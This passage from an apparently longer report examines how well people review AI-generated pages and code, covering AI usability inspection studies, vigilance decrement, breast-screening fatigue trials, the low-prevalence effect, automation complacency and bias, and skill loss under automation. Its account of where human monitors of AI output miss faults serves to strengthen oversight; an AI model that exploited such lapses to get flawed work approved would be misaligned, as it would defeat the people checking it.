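According to the paper's introduction, the AI models had higher precision than the specialists, but in its results the specialists had higher precision, though their lead over Gemini was small enough to be chance. The recall figures compare four people with one model at a time. The average specialist alone found about 25 defects, fewer than half as many as either model.

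Gemini found 20 of the specialists' 72 defects and ChatGPT found 24. Together they found 33 of the 72, and added 55 that no specialist had reported. On average, each specialist found 34% of the 72 defects, which matches Nielsen's average, but only 19% of the combined 127.

Nielsen and Landauer's formula would have partly predicted this. Four people found an average of 24.75 defects each and 72 different defects in total, which implies a p of about 0.21 and about 118 defects in all, close to 127. The match may be partly luck, since estimates from four people are rough and there may be more defects that nobody reported.

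The people and the models also made different mistakes. Both models reported missing feedback or input checks, which nobody could verify from a still screenshot, and Gemini reported two shades of green on buttons that were exactly the same colour. The specialists sometimes reported a personal preference as a defect, such as wanting to search by reviewer.

In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of overlap on a website about mining. GPT-4o identified 14 of the 66 problems that three experts had found, and 27 that the experts had missed. It also raised 27 false alarms, 40% of its reports after the researchers merged duplicates.

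The results for people are less likely to go out of date than those for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are old models. A current model might do considerably better against the same specialists, but newer work mostly addresses other questions. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), three reviewers judged whether each problem an AI reported was genuine, which can reveal false alarms but not missed problems. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) compares three models' ratings of 15,000 phone screens with those of a rule-based scorer. The models and the scorer agreed only weakly, and without human inspectors it isn't clear which was more accurate. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) ran GPT-4o three times on each of 30 websites and found it fairly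 consistent about whether problems existed, but less so about how serious they were. A model can repeat the same mistake, so this doesn't measure accuracy. In *ScreenProof*, Sun and colleagues tested current models on planted visual faults, but without a human baseline.

### Length and speed of a code review

The best-known figure for code review is a limit of about 400 lines at a time. Glyph repeats the common claim that people can't concentrate well enough to review more. The usual source is a study of code reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software. The study compared the number of defects reviewers reported with the amount of code they were reviewing.

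Like an approval log, a study of ordinary working reviews can't give a hit rate. Suppose a 400-line change contains four faults and the reviewer finds three, or 7.5 per thousand lines. If a 1,000-line change also contains four faults and the reviewer finds three, the rate falls to 3 per thousand, though the reviewer has done equally well. This could easily happen, because a large change may consist mostly of simple edits, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. So a lower number of faults found per line doesn't establish that the reviewer's concentration failed after 400 lines. A study of human-written code also can't show whether the same limit suits code from an AI agent. To test the limit, researchers would need to plant known faults in changes of different lengths, preferably using both kinds of code.

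A limit on lines also doesn't account for how long the reviewer spends on them. Of the four usability specialists Campos and colleagues recruited, the two quickest took 35 and 45 minutes and found 16 and 19 defects, while the other two took 95 and 170 minutes and found 34 and 30. But the quickest found 27 defects per hour and the slowest only 11. The slowest had split the work over three days, so a single exhausting session can't explain the low hourly rate. Perhaps people find the easy defects first and then need longer for each of the rest, so a reviewer who finds fewer in the second hour isn't necessarily tired. With only four inspectors, though, differences in skill or thoroughness could produce the same pattern.

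### Why plausible AI output may be harder to inspect

The usability experiments used interfaces designed by people, and faults in AI-made work may be harder to find. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that writing code by hand tests the programmer's understanding, because someone who doesn't understand an existing program usually can't make a difficult change to it. If an AI-written change has passed its automated checks, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and may sincerely believe they understand it.

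Spinellis also argues that faults are harder to see in AI-generated code than in code written by people. Language models generate likely sequences of words and symbols, so their code tends to look right even when it is wrong. A person's mistake might come from a lapse of memory or a misread specification, and a reviewer who approaches the problem differently has a good chance of noticing it.

Glyph also argues that a reviewer who knows a colleague can guess what to look for, such as missing tests from a beginner or old habits from a veteran. The colleague learns from comments too, so the reviewer can gradually stop checking for some mistakes. Glyph thinks a language model's errors are spread more evenly across the mistakes that beginners and experienced programmers make, so the reviewer has less idea where to concentrate. That makes bugs easier to miss, because people often fail to notice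 ones they aren't looking for.

Spinellis cites psychological research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", which found that people thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. He extrapolates from this that the same could be true of algorithms and software designs. Neither he nor Glyph reports an experiment in which reviewers missed more faults in AI-written code than in comparable human-written code. Spinellis also cites measured evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. That bias depends on believing that a machine produced the work, so it could occur even if the faults were no harder to see than those in human work.

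A simpler explanation for some of the difficulty is that builds, type checks and tests remove many of the obvious faults, whoever wrote the code. The faults that reach a reviewer are therefore disproportionately plausible. The discount fault is one of them, and a tired human programmer could easily have written it. Glyph also says that language models often make very common mistakes, because the code they were trained on contains many of them. Reviewers can learn to look for these mistakes, which might make some AI-written code easier to inspect than Spinellis suggests.

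Researchers could test his claim by planting the same faults in human-written and AI-written code, without telling reviewers which was which. If reviewers still missed more faults in the AI-written code, its appearance would be a likely cause. If they missed more only after learning that AI wrote it, the cause would be their trust in the machine.

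## How detection changes with time on task

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as people keep watching for rare signals. It often starts within half an hour, and researchers have reproduced it in the laboratory since the 1940s. Specialists who inspect medical images at their own pace show much less of it, perhaps none. Reviewing a finished page or a code change is more like their work than like the laboratory task.

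### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* dates the request to 1943.

Mackworth built a test that needed no knowledge of radar. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the double jump. Shalev gives the rate as 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the pointer's movements were double jumps.

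*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes among some observers who watched for two hours without a break, and declined more slowly after that. Later experiments with other tasks found that the whole decline usually takes 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Limiting reviews to an hour would therefore not prevent most of the decline.

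Mackworth also ran a version in which observers expected a telephone message during the watch. Waiting for it lowered their performance overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute this rise to the interruption itself, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another version, Mackworth told observers to expect more signals while an imaginary aircraft crossed a danger zone, and they did no better.

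### What makes the decline steeper

The pace of events strongly affects detection. People detect fewer signals when the events that need no response come quickly, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. Irregular timing also reduces detection, probably because people can't rest briefly between events. It is also harder to keep detecting signals that are faint or very brief, or that could appear anywhere on a display.

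In a 1979 experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, Raja Parasuraman tested how pace and memory together affect detection. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise, which they could do from the current sound alone. Others heard the same tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell over time in all four groups. Sensitivity (d') fell only in the group with both the fast pace and the remembered standard.

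Parasuraman's earlier survey of the literature had reached a similar conclusion, but a larger survey by Judi See and colleagues in 1995 found the decline in sensitivity to be much more widespread. They collected 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and measured how far sensitivity fell between the first and last parts of each session, relative to the random variation in scores. It fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71. The average was 0.72 in 45 fast conditions where people had to remember a standard for a sound or a light, and 0.74 in 30 similar conditions with nothing to remember, so the decline evidently doesn't require memory load.

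Pace still mattered for some combinations. When people compared letters or digits that were all in front of them, See's team predicted almost no loss at the slowest pace and a loss of about 0.5 at the fastest. When people compared a sound or a light with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0. For the other two combinations, a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted loss. Only eight conditions had people compare letters, digits or other symbols with a remembered standard, which is probably the closest task to reading a page against a half-remembered brief.

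### Does the watcher see less or object less?

A falling hit rate could come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. The first two teams to apply signal detection theory to the question disagreed in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criteria became stricter while d', the measure of sensitivity, held steady, although their observers' hit rates hadn't fallen. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d' fell when people watched a moving clock hand to detect brief pauses. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where observers had to choose which of several periods contained the signal and so couldn't decline to report one.

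Much of the later evidence comes from easy tasks with almost no false alarms, where a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer with a true d' of 4 sees 20 faulty pages and 100 sound ones in the morning, then the same numbers in the afternoon. The reviewer flags 18 of the faulty pages in the morning and 14 in the afternoon, having adopted a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity. At this level of sensitivity, the expected number of false alarms is well under one in either session, so both will probably have none. After the usual correction for zeros, the estimated d' falls from about 3.8 to 3.1, although the true d' is still 4.

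David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek made this argument in 2016 and ran an experiment to support it. People watched a series of words and responded whenever one named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, they included lures, which named animals without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. The lures attracted enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every word. It didn't fall when they compared only targets with lures, but the criterion still became stricter.

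That experiment weakens the case for lost sensitivity in short, easy tasks. It doesn't explain Parasuraman's result, because his listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which gives a better estimate of d' than yes-or-no answers do. In a 2017 reply, Fraulini and colleagues argued that Thomson's team had left out a large part of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and they also want someone to repeat the work of Parasuraman and See with methods that avoid the false alarm problem.

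Lapses of attention can make a reviewer seem both less able to spot faults and less willing to object. While a reviewer looks away, dozes or thinks about something else, both hits and false alarms stop. Suppose the rested reviewer of checkout pages, who catches 80% of faulty pages and flags 10% of sound ones, starts passing a quarter of all pages without really looking. The hit rate drops to 60% and the false alarm rate to 7.5%. The calculated d' falls from 2.1 to 1.7 and the criterion rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even though neither has changed on the pages that got any attention. Lapses would also lower a forced-choice score, so Mackworth and Taylor's result doesn't rule them out.

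Researchers can separate lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and lapses of attention by varying how obvious the signals are. Lapses make people miss obvious signals as well as faint ones, while lower sensitivity mostly affects faint ones. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found strong evidence of all three. When another team applied it to a larger set of data, lapses accounted for what had looked like lower sensitivity. The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported cause of the decline in detection. Some loss of sensitivity is likely in fast, demanding tasks, but its usual size is uncertain.

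### Why detection falls

Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews hold that watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. If so, harder and faster tasks should produce steeper declines in detection, and rest should reverse them. The results on pace fit this account. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment that also fits, in which people practised a task for several hundred trials until it became automatic and then showed no decline.

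Ian Robertson and Tom Manly put more weight on monotony. They think a repetitive task lets people respond by routine, without thinking about what they see. If so, easy, unvarying work should be the most dangerous, and variety should help. In some experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline. That is hard to explain by depleted resources, though they missed many signals throughout. But when another researcher had people watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signals. Nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference.

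Robertson's best-known evidence comes from a task in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who pressed for that digit more often also reported being more absent-minded in daily life. But Bedi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that these errors reflect a readiness to press, and that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the task to be a good measure of sustained attention.

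Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that people's attentional resources stay constant during a task, but people gradually lose control over them and more go to daydreaming. If so, off-task thoughts should increase during a watch, and something that pulls attention back could restore performance without rest. Mackworth's telephone message had roughly this effect, and depletion alone does not easily explain why people who had watched for an hour improved so suddenly.

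Exhaustion, monotony or weak control could each cause the lapses in which people miss signals. A stricter criterion for reporting signals may have a separate cause. A. Craig argued in 1978 that people overestimate how common signals are at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. He found good support for this in 30 published studies. Such learning would make hits and false alarms fall together even in someone who wasn't tired. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Mackworth's observers recovered after a break, which shouldn't have made them forget how rare the double jumps were.

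Klein and Feltmate expect several of these causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary by task. They also describe a similar decline in jumping spiders and say that caffeine reduced it. At least part of the decline in people therefore probably doesn't depend on specifically human causes such as boredom with an experiment.

### Skilled inspection in breast screening

The largest test outside the laboratory took place in England, where two readers check every woman's screening mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. If readers become less alert during a batch, two people who read it in the same order will both be least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one of them should mean that at least one fairly alert reader sees each case.

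Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether cancer detection changes when two readers review a batch in opposite orders instead of the same order. Their randomised trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. Software assigned each batch, typically of about 35 women, to one of the two arrangements. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The researchers had planned the trial to be large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women.

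This could have happened even if readers did decline, for example because second readers at most centres could see the first reader's decision. But the result was the same at the 16 centres where they couldn't. Individual readers' records are more direct evidence. A reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first, while the share of women the reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases.

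A batch of 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so for *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues joined consecutive batches from the same trial. They followed readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed within the next three years, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The share of cancers found did not change significantly. Recalls fell from 4.66% of women at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

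In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, the number of cancers found fell by 0.2 per thousand women, or 5%, over the first 100 cases after a break, while false alarms fell by 10 per thousand, or 19%. The study had no data on missed cancers and couldn't rule out that radiologists put difficult cases aside for later.

The English and Norwegian results are closer than they look, because the English data are compatible with a decline as large as Norway's as well as with no decline. The English odds ratio of 0.998 for every five extra cases compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds of finding a cancer over 100 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise.

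A stricter criterion could produce both sets of results. The English readers' false alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases of their day to 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. If d' stayed the same, a reader who caught 80% of cancers early in the day would later catch about 76%. That difference would be hard to detect even in a study of a million women, because only about 1% of them have cancer. Taylor Phillips and colleagues also favour a change in criterion, combined with a tendency to stop searching each image sooner. They suggest that English readers recall women so freely at first that the ones they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer.

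Based on these results, the researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. That condition matters because readers in the study could stop when they liked, so the data don't show what happens when someone wants to stop but has to continue. The trial also didn't record how many hours people had worked or how tired they felt. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that in a newer type of scan, with hundreds of views of each breast, fatigue may affect readers differently depending on their experience.

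### Which kinds of AI review resemble a vigil

A finished checkout page stays on the screen, as a mammogram does, so the reviewer can look for as long as necessary, go back to an earlier step, try a discount code or take a break. The reviewer must also give a verdict on each page, whereas Mackworth's observers responded only when they noticed a signal. Reviewing a code change is similar. These differences make a steep decline in detection in the first half-hour less likely than Mackworth's clock test would suggest.

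Supervising an agent by watching its commands scroll past is much closer to the clock test, because the agent sets the pace, most commands need no response, and a dangerous one may be visible only for a moment. Approval prompts fall somewhere in between, because each one waits for an answer but a long series can be very monotonous.

A reviewer can also lose control of the pace when work arrives too quickly. In one study, 22 airport baggage screeners showed little sign of a decline when images came at a low or medium rate, but a decline developed at a high rate. The same could happen to someone reviewing checkout pages with a growing queue and a release deadline that day. Keeping the brief open beside the page would at least remove the need to remember it, although the laboratory evidence that this helps comes from much simpler comparisons.

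Page reviewers may do worse than the English mammogram readers, because those readers had formal training, examined at least 5,000 cases a year and received regular audits of their results, including cancers that appeared after screening. People who approve an agent's pages may never hear about the faults they missed. But a reviewer who speeds up and rejects less during the afternoon isn't necessarily becoming careless, since the mammogram readers did the same and found at most slightly fewer cancers.

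### What breaks restore

In Mackworth's experiment, half an hour away from the clock restored detection completely. Much shorter breaks can also help. H. M. Jenkins found in 1958 that when people monitored a similar clock and responded to occasional flashes of light, a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of their responses. Some experiments with breaks have found no benefit.

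Safety rules are often based on the assumption that detection declines with time on task. British guidance for cervical screening laboratories called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules limit continuous viewing of baggage X-rays to 20 or 30 minutes. But in a study at an airport, screeners who worked for up to an hour and could stop when they chose detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for the usual 20 minutes. Screeners also felt more engaged when they could decide when to stop.

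Breaks affected the mammogram readers differently. Their recall rate rose back to 4.7% after at least 20 minutes away, and it was 5% at the start of a working day. Taylor Phillips and colleagues found no matching rise in the cancers they detected. The break mainly restored the readers' willingness to recall patients, and most of the extra recalls were false alarms. If reviewers of checkout pages respond in the same way, they will raise more objections after a break, many of them mistaken. That may still be worthwhile when a missed fault charges customers the wrong amount and a false alarm takes up ten minutes of someone's time.

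## Why rare faults and a trusted source make people miss more

People miss more faults when faults are rare and when they trust whatever produced or checked the work. Both effects can occur in a well-rested reviewer who has just started the day. The two conditions often occur together, because a good automated check removes most faults and gives the reviewer a reason to trust what remains.

### Missing what seldom appears

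Psychologists call the first problem the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, and 30% when only 1% did.

Rarity can also make specialists miss more. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The clinic and the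 session may have differed in other ways, such as interruptions, and an earlier radiology study found no significant effect of prevalence.

People also tend to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees overlapping text on every tenth page may therefore still miss a rare discount fault when it first appears.

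### Why people miss rare targets

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key by accident. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, fruit and other objects. Participants pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Half also had a third key that reversed their previous answer.

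| Share of pictures with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools missed without a correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Tools missed with the key, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Tools missed with the key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, people with the key corrected well over half of their misses without being told they had made a mistake. In those cases, they had seen the tool but answered too quickly. Answers took less than three seconds on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubt that such slips explain missed tumours. In later experiments with realistic baggage X-rays, a correction key didn't remove the effect of low prevalence. Slips are therefore more likely among people clicking through approval prompts than among people who spend ten minutes on a checkout page.

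Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (2010) that rarity separately changes how much evidence a person needs to report a target (the response criterion) and how long they search before giving up. In their experiment, people's criteria and the time they took to report "no target" both changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d') did not. A reviewer of the checkout page could miss the discount fault by noticing an odd charge and deciding it was probably right, or by approving the page before looking at the charge.

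The best-supported explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter for rare targets, with no reliable change in d'. Novices and professionals did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

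The shift was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback reminded them that targets were rare. Page reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback, so these laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead applied a category more broadly as examples of it became rarer. Reviewers who stop seeing serious faults might begin to object to trivial ones.

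Rarity may also make people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the apparent effect of rarity.

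Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity probably has some direct effect, partly because their best statistical models often only narrowly beat the alternatives. The pooled results also make mind wandering less convincing as the main cause, because lapses of attention lower the calculated d' and Caruso and colleagues found little or no fall in it.

### What helps people find rare targets

Warnings don't seem to help much. Fleck and Mitroff told people that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically, but those without a key to correct their answers still missed 31% of the tools when tools were rarest. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* also says that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

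*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one raised detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It placed short bursts of common targets, with feedback, among longer periods of rare targets without feedback. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) found in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* that showing the objects separately in space or time did not help.

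Changing what people expect or stand to gain has worked better. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers exaggerated how many targets participants had missed. Participants then reported targets more readily, and in one mammography task this reversed the usual effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards also reduce the effect. Managers probably shouldn't lie to reviewers about their mistakes, but they could praise someone for finding a serious fault instead of complaining about the delay. Planting known faults among the items under review works in a similar way to the bursts, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

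### Where to put the person

How often reviewers see faults depends on where in the process they review. In the two earlier examples, about 1% of the pages that passed a good check were faulty, compared with 59 of the 140 pages that the design critic ProofJudge flagged. Similarly, *How one block of trials influences the next* says that cancer may be present in 0.5% of breast-screening images, but is much more common among images referred to a radiologist because a first screening looked suspicious.

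People who read only flagged work will find more of the faults in it, but they can't find faults in pages they never see. In the ProofJudge example, the 860 pages that the critic passes include 41 faulty ones. For illustration, we can assume the reviewer misses 12% of the faulty pages among the flagged ones and 30% among the rest, which were the radiologists' miss rates at high and low prevalence.

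| What the person reads | Pages read | Faulty pages stopped by the person | Faulty pages that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pages only | 140 | 52 | 48 |
| Passed pages only | 860 | 29 | 12 |

The second row assumes that the agent correctly repairs every flagged page without human help. Someone reading flagged pages stops one faulty page for about every three they read, compared with one for every 30 for someone reading passed pages. A team with little time for review should therefore start with the flagged pages. But if it reads only those, the critic has to be good at finding the faults that matter most. A better critic would also leave fewer than 41 faulty pages unread, but it would make faults even rarer for anyone who checked the passed pages.

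A reviewer who reads only flagged pages sees visual defects more often, because the critic flags pages for those. Discount faults appear among the flagged pages only by chance, so they are probably as rare there as among all pages. A box drawn around overlapping text may also lead the reviewer to fix the text and approve the page without trying the payment form.

### Watching a machine that usually works

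In 1993 Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the classic experiment on automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it is reliable. Participants used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. Participants had to notice any malfunctions the system missed, and it did miss some.

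For some people, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than people with a changing one. In a second experiment, people only had to watch for malfunctions, and they noticed failures very well whether or not the system's reliability changed.

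Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and practice alone didn't remove it. A developer who reviews an agent's checkout page while writing other code is in a similar position to the people flying the simulator. Someone who is only testing the page should be less susceptible, but still has to look for rare faults.

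### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't report. In code review, according to *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, accepting a duplicated routine is an error of commission and overlooking a missing test is an error of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts too, and that training or instructions don't prevent it.

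Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. They showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The wrong suggestions may not explain the whole difference, because the right ones may have improved accuracy.

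More recent medical experiments report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the rate would be higher if only assessments with wrong AI advice were counted. Time pressure didn't change how often experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

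The experts in that study had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's estimate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, so people who see the AI's answer from the start might follow it more often. A reviewer of a finished page usually sees the AI's answer first, because the agent has already chosen how the discount works.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI help, four weeks apart. In only 0.6% of observations were they right without help but wrong with it, and they adopted the AI's mistake in 0.2%. In 93 observations, a pathologist with AI help gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, but in 81 of these the pathologist was also wrong without help. Counting all 93 as automation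 bias would have exaggerated it nearly eightfold. The low rates also depend on how often the AI was wrong, so they can't be compared directly with the results from the misled radiologists.

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The public's rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0%, and the cadets' was 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission, but a page reviewer may be more likely to make errors of omission. When every test has passed, the reviewer has no advice to weigh and has to think of a problem that nobody has mentioned.

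It isn't clear that people make these mistakes because the source is a machine. Gaube and colleagues gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites other research which found that people penalise machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. Removing the AI's name from a code change might therefore do little to help a reviewer who has already seen a green tick beside it.

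### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that better automation can leave people less able to take over when it fails. Designers of industrial plants automated the tasks they could and left operators to monitor the system and handle the rest. But operators keep their skills by using them, and they understand the current state of a plant partly because they have been running it. An operator who takes over after months of watching may be out of practice and has to work out the state of the plant while dealing with an emergency. Bainbridge also noted that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would lack this experience.

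Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They say developers become less familiar with the code they have to review and then struggle to fix even simple problems. They add that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skills to supervise one. Much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of AI use, so it doesn't establish how quickly a reviewer's ability declines.

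Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that, in his own experimental research, AI help that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time, and they were worse at detecting even obvious errors when it later gave wrong answers. His article gives no error rates.

A reviewer's loss of skill could cancel out the benefit of a better automated check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 checkout pages are faulty, the check catches 80% of them, and a practised reviewer catches 80% of the rest, so two faulty pages get through. If the check improves to 90% but the reviewer, now out of practice, catches only 60%, two still get through. Bainbridge's argument is more serious for someone who has to take over from an agent halfway through a database migration than for a page reviewer, who can usually hold back a page with a fault they don't understand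 and ask someone else.

### When checking less makes sense

Checking a reliable source less can also be a sensible use of time. A check is worth making if

q × h × L > k

where q is the share of items that are faulty, h the reviewer's hit rate, L the loss from an escaped fault and k the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs $5, an escaped fault costs $200 and the reviewer catches 80% of faults. If 5% of the pages are faulty, the average check saves $8. If only 1% are faulty, it saves $1.60, which is less than it costs. But if the fault charges thousands of customers the wrong amount and costs $2,000, a check at 1% saves $16 and is worth making.

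A stricter criterion can be rational too. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should flag a page when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a faulty page as from a sound one:

B = ((1 − q) / q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln(B)/d'. Suppose the earlier reviewer, with a d' of 2.1, checks pages of which 1% are faulty, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then B is 4.95 and the best c is about 0.76. At that criterion, the reviewer would catch about 61% of the faulty pages and flag about 3.5% of the sound ones. These rates are almost the same as those of the reviewer whose hit rate fell from 80% to 60% during the day, who may simply have learned how rare faults were. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the best criterion would catch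 only 13% of the faulty pages.

This defence works only if the reviewer has a good idea of how common and how serious faults are. Someone who never hears about faults that got past review may think a source is more reliable than it is, and checking less gives them fewer chances to find out. A reviewer who skips a check also saves their own time, while any resulting harm may fall on customers. Spatola similarly argues that relying on a machine can be rational for officials working under time pressure and productivity targets.

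Weak incentives may also explain some of the experimental results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Three of the nine gave specialists realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence, and all four studies without the bias did the same. Specialists both know more and care more about the task, so this comparison can't show whether knowledge or incentives explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists were also specialists, but they still gave far fewer correct ratings when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

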